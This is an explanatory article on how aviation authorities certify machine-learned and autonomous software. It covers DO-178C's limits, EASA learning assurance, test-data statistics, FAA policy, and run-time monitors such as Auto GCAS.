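Many of the tasks engineers most want learned software to do have no such algorithm. American flight rules require anyone operating an aircraft to watch for others so as to "see and avoid" them, and to stay "well clear" of an aircraft that has the right of way. Pilots apply these rules with judgement, but a software team would have to decide what counts as another aircraft in a camera image, including a white glider against snow, a balloon, or a speck that hardly moves because it is on a collision course.

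DO-178C cannot reveal missing requirements, because testers derive their tests from the requirements that exist. Boeing could have written a better requirement for MCAS, but for see and avoid, engineers can keep adding requirements without ever learning how many are missing. With machine learning, the training examples in effect become part of the specification, so if the images include no balloons, the team may never have specified how the software should respond to one.

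Engineers can reduce the problem by separating detection from avoidance. Once the software has another aircraft's position and motion, they can specify the avoidance precisely, as the published logic of TCAS II does. RTCA has also defined "well clear" numerically for some large drones, using distances of 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically and the time left before the aircraft meet. Detection is harder to specify, because a requirement to find, say, 99% of aircraft at three kilometres means little without a description of the weather, backgrounds and aircraft types it covers. DO-178C offers no method for showing that a set of test images fairly represents those conditions.

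Another reply is that authorities have never had a complete specification for pilots either. They train and examine pilots, then let them gain experience. This is a good argument for judging a system by its performance, but examiners can assume many things about a pilot that they would have to check in a neural network, for example that a pilot who recognises a white aircraft in the test will also recognise a red one.

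### Approval of a fixed version

An approval based on DO-178C covers one identified version of the software. The MCAS revisions show why this matters, because an analysis of Revision C was no substitute for one of Revision E. When engineers change hand-written code, they can trace which requirements, lines and tests the change affects and repeat only the relevant checks. Retraining a neural network may alter every weight, so they cannot use tracing to narrow down which checks to repeat. Even a change to one weight can matter, as the small network showed.

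Frequent updates are therefore expensive, and software that continues to learn in flight does not fit the certification process at all. Within days, each aircraft in a fleet could be running a different program that nobody had examined. For now, regulators and standards committees avoid this problem by excluding such software. The FAA distinguishes "learned" software, whose training has ended, from "learning" software, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency's initial approvals will cover only the learned kind. The draft standard that SAE International and EUROCAE describe also covers only models that do not adapt in service.

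There is a strong case for keeping software fixed between approvals. In the A320 recall, EASA could order airlines to return to an earlier version because everyone knew exactly which version each aircraft had. A manufacturer can still learn from experience by recording data in flight, retraining the software on the ground and submitting the result for approval. This causes a delay, during which the whole fleet keeps a known weakness. The delay matters less when the software's surroundings change slowly, as they do around an established runway.

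### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland shows how far conventional certification can go with software that makes decisions. It is an emergency system for small aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can activate automatically. It then selects an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. It plans a route, flies the approach, lands and brakes to a stop, broadcasting spoken radio messages along the way.

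The FAA first approved Autoland in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. According to King Air Magazine, the system won that year's Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, as the first certified autonomous system of its kind. Garmin said about 1,700 aircraft had Autoland by the time of its first emergency landing, according to Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system*.

That landing took place on 20 December 2025. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) describes how a Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, on a repositioning flight with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin rapidly lost pressure. The operator's chief executive told FLYING that Autoland activated on its own once the cabin altitude exceeded safe levels. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the pilots put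 on oxygen masks and decided to leave it engaged. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

One successful emergency landing adds little statistical evidence. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who knew only of that success would give the next emergency landing a two-in-three chance of succeeding. The FAA had to base its approval on the development process, analysis and testing, as it does for other avionics.

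Autoland also avoids several difficulties that a fully autonomous aircraft would face. Engineers can list the information it needs to choose an airport and write requirements for how it uses that information. Its radio messages let controllers clear other traffic out of the way, so the aircraft has less need to see and avoid that traffic itself. In an emergency where nobody on board can fly, even an imperfect landing system greatly improves the chances of survival, whereas an aircraft that relied on the same software for every flight would need a far lower failure rate.

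The software's requirements can still be wrong. Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado* reports that the automated radio calls during the Colorado flight announced "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious. The message probably reflected a built-in assumption about why the system would activate. It did no apparent harm, but it misinformed controllers about who could take over.

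### The Overarching Properties

In December 2015 the FAA convened a workshop to look for a more general basis for approval than a long list of objectives. The result was the Overarching Properties, three properties that together are supposed to justify approving a product. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains them as follows:

- **Intent** means that the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, measured against what the people responsible actually need, including what safety and the law demand.
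- **Correctness** means that the product does what the description specifies under foreseeable conditions, both normal and abnormal.
- **Innocuity** means that any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Of the earlier examples, MCAS lacked Intent, even if its code matched its requirements. The spoiler program with missing brackets lacked Correctness, although it passed its four tests. A leftover maintenance routine that could deploy the spoilers in flight would violate Innocuity. Innocuity is especially hard to show for neural networks, because engineers cannot easily separate the parts that a requirement calls for from the rest.

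The working group first tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has these properties, but case studies completed in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, so it turned to explicit arguments instead. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) gives guidance on building and judging them. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway) points out that an applicant under the Overarching Properties must propose and justify the objectives as well as negotiate how to meet them, whereas under DO-178C the objectives already exist. This gives an applicant with a new technology more freedom but makes the authority's judgement harder.

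Critics doubt that such broad properties can guide an actual approval. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls them too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance without refinement. Daw and Holloway reply that the breadth is deliberate and point to more than a dozen case studies. In one, on a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery, the researchers established Innocuity but could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because of doubts about how well the data represented real conditions. The properties helped them find this gap, but they would still need better data to close it.

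The framework also leaves part of the specification problem unaddressed. It requires the safety assessment to cover the whole implementation, which would have ruled out ending the assessment of MCAS at Revision C. But it lets applicants assume, without justification, that the people responsible know enough to express what they need, which is in doubt for a task such as see and avoid.

Progress towards official acceptance has been slow. Paul, Prince and colleagues wrote in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) that the FAA and NASA were still considering the properties as a foundation for an alternative means of compliance. They applied the properties to a hypothetical neural network that uses camera images to help keep an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. They assumed it was a Level A function to test their arguments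 rigorously, and concluded that the approach was promising but needed further work to be robust and practical.

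## How neural networks in aircraft are assured

EASA has spent several years developing learning assurance to fill the gaps that DO-178C leaves. Learning assurance is the counterpart of development assurance for components trained on data. The applicant must give good reason to be confident that its team has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained network performs well enough on inputs outside its training data.

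EASA has published the method in concept papers, which tell manufacturers what to expect before binding rules exist. The March 2024 edition, *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, divides the work into four building blocks. In the trustworthiness analysis, the applicant describes the system and its operating conditions, then assesses safety, information security and ethics. One ethical concern, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, is that people may lose skills they no longer practise. AI assurance covers the learning process and the explanations that engineers need. Human factors covers what pilots need to know and how they share work with the software. AI safety risk mitigation adds protection where uncertainty remains after the other three blocks.

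### AI levels and assurance levels

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority people give them. The table follows the scale that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, with examples from traffic avoidance.

| AI level | Role of the software | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision | Cleans up sensor data for later study |
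| 1 | Helps a person to perceive, understand or decide | Marks another aircraft on a display or suggests a turn |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Makes the turn while a pilot supervises and can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Makes the turn with nobody on board in control |

EASA uses a separate scale, the usual development assurance levels (DALs), for how much harm a failure could do. If a manufacturer trained a neural network to do the job of TCAS II, the network would belong to AI Level 1, because the pilot still decides whether to follow the advisory and flies the manoeuvre. But it would need DAL B, because a wrong advisory is a hazardous failure condition.

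Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying that it will initially accept only applications whose learned components contain no DAL A or B items. EASA also refuses to lower a network's assurance level simply because the network is part of a larger system.

### From data to a network in the aircraft

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design steps running down one side and the matching checks running up the other. EASA staff and the Swiss company Daedalean added a second V for data and training, which makes a W. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps and apply their ideas to a Daedalean system that finds other aircraft in camera images. For a detector of that kind, the work would run roughly as follows:

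1. Engineers write the system requirements in the usual way, including the range at which the detector must find a light aircraft and the weather and light in which it must work.
2. They collect images, label the aircraft in them, and divide the images into training, validation and test sets.
3. Before training, they choose which types of network to try, how to measure performance and how to pick the best candidate.
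4. They train candidates on the training set, compare them on the validation set and make adjustments until they have one network.
5. They run that network on the test set, estimate how well it will perform on new images, and give its failures to the safety engineers.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machines used for training.
7. They check the converted network's accuracy, speed and memory use, and integrate it with the other equipment.
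8. In a separate check, reviewers confirm that the data met the requirements and that the team used it correctly throughout.
9. Engineers verify the complete system against the original requirements.

Step 6 can undermine the test results from step 5. Engineers often store a network's weights with fewer digits to make it run faster, and the rounding can change its answer for a borderline image. The team therefore has to show that the converted network still performs as measured. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training computers and their software, and to concentrate on the finished network. Most DO-178C teams take a similar approach to their compiler, concentrating on the compiled program.

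The data must be controlled as strictly as the code. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations will have to define the operational domain, show that the data represents it, trace where the data came from and keep the training, validation and test sets independent. If a team randomly splits the images from one flight among the three sets, the test set will contain near-copies of training images, and test results will overstate the network's performance.

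The most important properties of the data are completeness, which means that it covers the whole domain, and representativeness, which means that conditions appear in about the same proportions as in service. Completeness is hard to achieve because ten conditions such as haze, sun angle and type of terrain, with five values each, produce nearly ten million combinations, more than any team can photograph. The two aims also conflict. Adding extra images of balloons makes the set more complete but less representative, because balloons are rare. A team can deal with this by testing rare conditions separately.

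### What 38,000 test images can establish

EASA's guidance asks for a quantified limit on how far performance in service could differ from performance in testing. The simplest way to get one is statistical. Suppose the detector gives a wrong answer for a fraction p̂ of n test images, while p is its true error rate over all the images it could meet in its domain. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

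P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For an estimate within one percentage point, ε is 0.01. For 99.9% confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.001, so

n = ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.01²) = 7.6 ÷ 0.0002 ≈ 38,000.

This works for a network of any size and doesn't require anyone to understand the weights, but it depends on several conditions that are hard to meet.

The samples must be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second collects 38,000 in about 21 minutes, but successive images are almost identical, so most add very little information. Recording 38,000 independent encounters with other aircraft would take a very large flight-test programme.

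The samples must also come from the conditions of actual service, and even then a network with a low average error rate can have a serious weakness. If 1% of the images show aircraft against snow, a network that misses every one of those aircraft adds only one percentage point to its overall error rate. The test set would contain about 380 snow images, which is enough to estimate the error rate over snow to within ten percentage points. Testers would therefore detect a total failure over snow, but only if they analysed those images separately.

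Finally, the team must not use the test set to choose the network. If it compares 100 candidates on the same images and keeps the best, the guarantee has to hold for all 100, and the team needs about 61,000 images. Cima and colleagues warn that teams must control such comparisons carefully.

The same reasoning explains why a good score on the training data means so little. Training picks one network out of all those it could have produced. A small network with a million weights, each stored in eight bits, has 2^8,000,000 possible settings, and a guarantee covering all of them would require about 28 billion images. Mathematicians have found tighter limits for some networks, but using a separate test set takes far less effort.

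None of this comes close to the target for catastrophic failures. Take the most favourable case, in which the detector makes no mistakes at all. By the formula for failure-free testing, 99.9% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹ requires

n = ln 1,000 ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 6.9 billion samples,

and each sample would have to stand for an independent hour of flight. Even the limit for a major failure condition, 10⁻⁵ per hour, would require about 690,000 hours without a failure.

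Tracking software combines several images, so an aircraft does not depend on a single one, but a detector's misses tend to repeat from one image to the next. A detector that overlooks a white glider against snow will probably overlook it in the next four images as well, just as Knight and Leveson's programs tended to fail on the same inputs. The chance of missing the same aircraft five times in a row is therefore higher than the one in ten billion expected if the detector missed 1% of aircraft independently in each image.

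The shortage of statistical evidence matters more for a neural network than for conventional software because reviewers cannot trace the network's behaviour to requirements. This is a good reason to keep networks out of the most critical functions unless another part of the aircraft, such as a trusted monitor, can catch their errors.

EASA supported the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project, which examined practical methods and tools for assessing how well neural networks generalise to new inputs, how robust they are, and whether the data is complete and representative.

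### Robustness and explainability

A network that is accurate on average can still change its answer when the input changes very slightly. Testers look for this by altering images that the network handles correctly, for example by adding noise, dimming the light or simulating dirt on the lens. If an aircraft in the image is still easy to see, the network should still detect it. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible alterations, because raising or lowering each pixel of a one-megapixel image by a single step of brightness can produce 2^1,000,000 different images. For some networks, a mathematical proof can show that the answer stays the same for all of them.

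EASA also requires explainability, which means giving people understandable and relevant information about how the system produces its results. Engineers and accident investigators need technical detail, and one common tool for them is a heat map, which shows the parts of an image that most affected the output. If the map for a traffic detector highlights the horizon instead of the aircraft, the network has probably learned a pattern in the training images that will not hold elsewhere. A map centred on the aircraft is weaker evidence that the network works properly, because it does not show which features in that area the network used.

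Pilots need much less explanation. In the few seconds they have to react, they can use a marker on a display and a warning that the detector is unreliable in the current weather. EASA wants the explanation to suit the user and the time available. When nobody can fully understand a network, EASA expects the applicant to add other safety measures. It also expects the system to record data so that the manufacturer can monitor performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident.

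### European law and EASA's proposals

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. In transport, most of these requirements apply to manufacturers indirectly. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's civil aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes aviation rules. The Act made similar changes to EU law on marine equipment and railways. Manufacturers will therefore deal mainly with their existing regulators.

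ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* reports that EU amendments to the AI Act and the aviation regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the aviation changes as minor and said they were intended to ensure that the high-risk requirements are applied consistently.

Another amendment narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps to determine whether a system is high-risk. Under the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), software intended only to assist users or optimise performance does not have a safety function. A network that suggests an economical cruising altitude might therefore not count as high-risk, though it would still need approval under aviation rules.

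EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act. According to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers AI Levels 1 and 2. It applies to supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which software finds patterns in unlabelled data.

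The proposal caps, at least initially, how critical a function AI may perform, and it bars safety-related systems from learning while in service. Manufacturers may retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. They must monitor its performance in service.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would fit these general specifications into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for it, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list regulations on aircraft design, drones, crew licensing, air traffic control and aerodromes, among others. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and that as of September EASA had not responded to the comments or published the second proposal. Meanwhile, EASA handles applications one at a time, using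 special conditions based on its concept papers.

### The 2026 concept paper

In June 2026 EASA released another concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the paper extends the guidance to AI Level 3 and to two more techniques, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI.

In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator, according to a score that engineers define. This complicates the statistical argument. Engineers can collect test images for a traffic detector in advance because the detector does not affect which aircraft appear in front of it. Software that steers the aircraft partly determines the situations it meets next, so a retrained version may fly into situations that never arose in the old tests. The score can also be wrong, just as a written requirement can. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from stored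 facts and rules. People can read each rule, but they may not foresee what many rules will produce in combination.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes several ideas for applying the framework, including credit for "net safety benefit". If an AI system clearly made operations safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one step, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The argument is that certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a system fails and ignored the accidents it prevents. However, lowering the level by one step makes the tolerated failure probability a hundred times higher, and the benefit is still a forecast at the time of approval. Less rigorous development would make that forecast less reliable.

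Another idea, "delegated oversight", concerns aircraft that no person is watching. An independent system would supervise them instead, to meet the AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight. It is debatable whether software can legally count as human oversight. Using one system to supervise another is more familiar in engineering, but it moves part of the assurance problem to the supervising system, which would need strong evidence of its own.

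The post also mentions shadow operations, in which the software runs during real flights without controlling anything. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would pass 690,000 hours in about three months. Shadow operations are therefore a realistic source of evidence for failure rates around 10⁻⁵, if someone can work out afterwards what the right answers were.

### The FAA's approach and the joint standard

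The FAA develops its policy from individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, tells applicants to use existing safety requirements and methods except where these prove inadequate, and to begin with low-risk functions. The FAA settles new questions case by case, as it did with Collins Aerospace over the network that recommends cruising altitudes. Its guidance will therefore reflect experience with real products, but until that guidance exists, applicants cannot be sure what the FAA will accept. The FAA acknowledges in the roadmap that this uncertainty hinders adoption. EASA gives applicants more notice but is more likely to write rules that do not suit the eventual products.

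The two authorities also describe AI differently. EASA's guidance for AI Level 2 refers to "human-AI teaming". The FAA wants to avoid such language and states that AI "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". It argues that treating software like a colleague blurs the designer's responsibility for it and may lead pilots to expect human-like mistakes from a system that fails quite differently. The FAA's concern seems justified, particularly for software that fluently explains what it is doing.

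SAE International and EUROCAE have a joint committee writing a standard that could bring the two approaches together, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Both authorities take part. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first edition in mid-2026 and reported that it will cover only DAL C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft late that year, targeted for 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is targeted for June 2027.

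The FAA's more basic reservation is that the draft emphasises how a team develops a network over how the finished network performs. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error on new data, the confidence in that estimate and the sensitivity of the output to small changes in the input, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA accepts DO-178C, which also emphasises the development process, but reviewers can trace conventional code to requirements. Even perfect training records reveal little about what a network will do with an unusual input.

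Research for the FAA also suggests that existing methods will not be enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 project, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. It also examines run-time assurance and contingency plans as ways to reduce risk.

### Whether any learned cockpit function has approval

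The industry has been expecting a first European approval for some time. Dubois's *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* reported that, according to EASA's AI programme manager, the agency's framework would enable one in 2025. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* said that runway-overrun alerting might come first, followed by traffic detection, within 12 months. An overrun alert warns pilots that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. The best-known traffic detector is PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics company Avidyne.

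Both are natural starting points because they only advise the crew, who still fly the aircraft. If the detector misses another aircraft, the pilots can still look for it through the window, although they may look less carefully once they trust the detector.

EASA does not appear to have approved either by September 2026. In a paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities that month, it described AI for assisting aircrew as something that people were already exploring and named no approved product. This is only indirect evidence, since a policy paper need not mention every approval. In the United States, the agreement with Collins settled how the company could show compliance but did not approve a product.

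The FAA's roadmap describes the risk models in the ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems as "developed through machine learning", and the FAA already permits ACAS Xa in American airspace. By that description, aircraft fly with a learned function today. But reviewers can inspect the ACAS Xa tables, so the system is a weak precedent for a network trained on photographs.

More autonomous systems are probably much further away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at AI Level 2 before 2035. He gave the same date for Level 3 systems that a person can override, and 2050 for those that nobody can override.

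### The pilots' objections

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations across Europe, accepts AI as support but wants people to remain "the sole decision-making authority". In comments to Halldale, it warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. EASA's AI Level 2 conflicts with this position because it allows software to act automatically under human oversight.

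EASA demands stronger safeguards as the system's authority increases, and limits how critical its function may be. It also agrees with the pilots that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person needs training, timely alerts and a practical way to override the system and recover.

The ECA's objection to giving software authority is hard to limit to AI, because Garmin Autoland and the A380's automatic TCAS mode already give conventional software such authority. Crews often respond incorrectly to TCAS advisories, so reserving every decision for people would sacrifice some safety.

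The ECA objects more strongly to "black box" systems. It considers software unsuitable for safety-critical use if nobody can understand or track how it reaches decisions, and says that labelling software as AI should not excuse a lower standard. It also fears that a system at the edge of its operational design domain might stop giving answers, or give false ones without alerting the crew. EASA's explainability requirements should help pilots notice such problems, but they do not let reviewers trace a network's behaviour back to its requirements. Taken literally, the ECA's standard would exclude most image-recognition networks, whereas EASA is prepared to accept evidence about data and performance at the lower assurance levels.

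The two sides may also disagree over data. Learning assurance requires large amounts of representative data, and for many cockpit functions the obvious source is recordings of working pilots. The ECA wants the data used only with pilots' collective consent, protection from punitive use and an agreement to compensate pilots for any commercial value. It also wants the data restricted to the system originally certified, so that a manufacturer could not use it to train a different product.

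## How a simple monitor can limit software that cannot be fully verified

Learning assurance cannot yet justify giving a neural network control of a function whose failure would be catastrophic. Run-time assurance works around this by letting the complex software control the vehicle while a simpler monitor stands ready to hand over to a safe fallback if the vehicle gets close to a limit. Engineers then have to prove much less about the complex software, because its mistakes should not cause an accident as long as the monitor and the fallback work.

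### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The idea is older than today's neural networks. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller for normal flight alongside a second one based on the simpler control laws of the 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the range of speeds and manoeuvres that the older design could handle. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the general form, called the Simplex architecture, to a 1998 paper on safely upgrading control software while it runs.

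A Simplex system has a complex controller, a safety controller and a decision module that chooses between them. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains how engineers can find the boundary. They describe the vehicle's state as a list of numbers, x, such as its deviations from the desired height and speed. They then look for a function

V(x) = xᵀPx,

where P is a table of weights, that always decreases while the safety controller is in charge. The states in which V is below a chosen value form an ellipsoid. If the whole ellipsoid lies within the safety limits, the safety controller will never leave it, so any software at all may control the vehicle inside it. A newer version of the decision module works out, at each step, whether the safety controller could still keep the vehicle safe after the complex controller has had one more step. If not, it switches immediately.

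This guarantee holds only while the safety controller and the decision module keep running correctly. The original Simplex design protects against faults in the complex controller, but not against a crash of a computer that runs all three components.

The standards body ASTM International turned the idea into an aviation standard, F3269, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Its "complex function" can be anything that engineers have not developed to accepted aviation standards, including a neural network, a computer from a car or even a human pilot. The table shows the parts, using a system that prevents collisions with the ground as an example.

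| Part | Task | Example | Must be assured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal flight | Pilot | No |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data | Rejects impossible sensor readings | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects when a limit is near | Compares the predicted path with a terrain map | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on commands from one source at a time | Gives control to the autopilot | Yes |
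| Recovery function | Returns the aircraft to safety | Autopilot that pulls up | Yes |

Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the 2021 edition, explain that the assured parts need the design assurance level (DAL) that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If that function's failure would be catastrophic, all the assured parts need DAL A. Run-time assurance therefore requires the same rigour, but applies it to parts that are simple enough to check.

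A monitor could also make updates easier to certify. ASTM intends manufacturers to be able to change the complex function after certification with little change to the approval, which would help those that retrain a network often. But a retrained network might reach the monitor's limit more often than the old one, giving the monitor more chances to fail. European applicants may also have trouble getting full credit for the monitor, since EASA refuses to lower a network's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system.

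### The latest moment to act

Suppose a fighter is diving towards flat ground and losing 120 metres of height every second. The monitor takes 0.25 seconds to measure the descent, predict the path and switch to the autopilot. The autopilot then takes one second to roll the wings level, while the dive continues, and three seconds to pull out. During the pull, the rate of descent falls steadily to zero, so it averages 60 metres per second.

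| Stage | Calculation | Height lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and switching | 120 × 0.25 | 30 m |
| Rolling level | 120 × 1 | 120 m |
| Pulling out | 60 × 3 | 180 m |
| Total | | 330 m |

If the engineers add 30 metres for errors in the map and the aircraft's position, the monitor must act no lower than 360 metres above the ground, three seconds before impact. A monitor that checks ten times a second must allow for the 12 metres the aircraft falls between checks. At 365 metres it has to act at once, because the next check will come at 353 metres.

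An unnoticed extra half-second of delay would use up 60 metres, twice the margin, and the aircraft would hit the ground. ASTM therefore requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery.

A monitor that acts much earlier would interrupt routine manoeuvres. For example, a pilot whose wings are already level could begin a planned pull-out at 480 metres and descend no lower than 300 metres, but a monitor set to act at 600 metres would interrupt this manoeuvre every time.

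A gentler recovery has to start sooner. The pull in this example is about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, note that certified civil autopilots generally stay below 2 g. At 2 g, the same pull-out would take about 12 seconds and 720 metres, and the monitor would have to act at 900 metres.

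### The system on American fighters

The best-documented example of run-time assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), developed by Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. It prevents pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high g-forces. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014.

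Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. When a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, but the pilot can override it. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the FAA VAIL Project team building open-source versions, lists the design requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid collisions with the ground.

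Preventing crashes comes last among Auto GCAS's priorities because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, which leaves them unprotected. An unnecessary pull-up can also distract or disorient a pilot. Auto GCAS therefore does nothing if it cannot verify its sensor data or if the danger is not yet imminent, even though it will miss some real emergencies as a result.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, perhaps because the count is older. People can also disagree about what counts as a save, since they must judge what the pilot would have done without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits a different version of the system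 with saving three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. In two other cases, the article says, the pilots had passed out but regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery.

The crash rate is less open to interpretation. *FAA VAIL Project* says F-16s have had no accidents of this kind since the Air Force installed the system more than eight years earlier. Most of these figures come from organisations that built or promote Auto GCAS, but its customers seem convinced. The US Navy is preparing to install it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

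### Can engineers state what is unsafe?

Auto GCAS enforces an unusually clear limit, which is that the aircraft must stay above the ground. A geofence, the boundary of the area in which a drone may fly, is equally clear. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone whose monitor ends the flight if the drone crosses its geofence.

Many bad decisions break none of a monitor's limits until it is too late to correct them. If Garmin Autoland chose an unsuitable airport, the aircraft could fly there safely and be in trouble only on arrival, with little fuel left. Engineers could add a rule about fuel, but they would again be listing requirements without knowing how many were missing. A monitor can enforce a minimum distance from other aircraft, but it cannot replace all the judgement a pilot needs to "see and avoid" them.

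### Can the monitor see the danger for itself?

Auto GCAS uses a terrain map, so it works even when the pilot can see nothing. The map does not have to be perfect. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested a NASA system for light aircraft. Its compressed map typically showed the ground about 15 feet too high, because the compression method errs on the safe side. Even with the largest error they found, 150 feet, the simulated aircraft recovered.

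Live sensor data is harder to trust. ASTM's input manager would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees, but it could accept a wrong heading of 200 degrees because that value is plausible. The false sensor readings that triggered MCAS on the 737 MAX show how dangerous an automatic protection can be when it relies on one source. Comparing independent sensors would catch more of these errors.

The problem is most serious when the complex function is itself a detector. If a neural network detects other aircraft in camera images, a monitor using the same images may well miss a white glider that the network also misses. The monitor needs another source of data, such as radar. But if engineers had a simple detector that never missed an aircraft, they would have little need for the network.

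The monitor's detector can be much cruder than the network. It has to find only objects close enough to require an escape, while the network can identify objects at long range so that the vehicle can take a smoother path. Researchers are working on this division of labour. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the architecture from control to perception and lets the learned and safety-critical parts cooperate. It favours different algorithms or types of sensor over duplicate components, because duplication gives little protection against design faults, which are common in learned software.

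### Is there always a safe fallback?

For a train, the fallback is usually to brake. A metro train travelling at 80 km/h and slowing by one metre per second every second needs about 250 metres to stop, plus 44 metres if the brakes take two seconds to respond. It can then stand still while someone works out what went wrong. Stopping removes most dangers, but not all of them, such as a fire in a tunnel.

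An aeroplane has to keep moving to stay in the air, so after Auto GCAS pulls it away from the ground, someone or something must still fly it to a runway and land. On a fighter, the pilot does this. A pilotless aircraft needs a fallback that can finish the flight, which makes the trusted part of the system considerably larger.

ASTM deals with gaps in the fallback by restricting where the system may operate. Designers work out the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble, D_M, and the set in which a recovery function can deal with it, D_RF. The system may operate only where the two overlap:

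D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M.

A light aircraft flying slowly up a narrowing valley can leave this region without any software fault, once it can neither climb above the slopes nor turn round. Fighters climb so well that Auto GCAS needs only one escape manoeuvre, but systems for slower aircraft also need climbing turns to the left and right. Hook and colleagues simulated a Cessna 172 and found that the NASA system prevented a collision in 98.45% of 49,804 activations. Many of the roughly 770 failures occurred near stalling speed in steep mountains.

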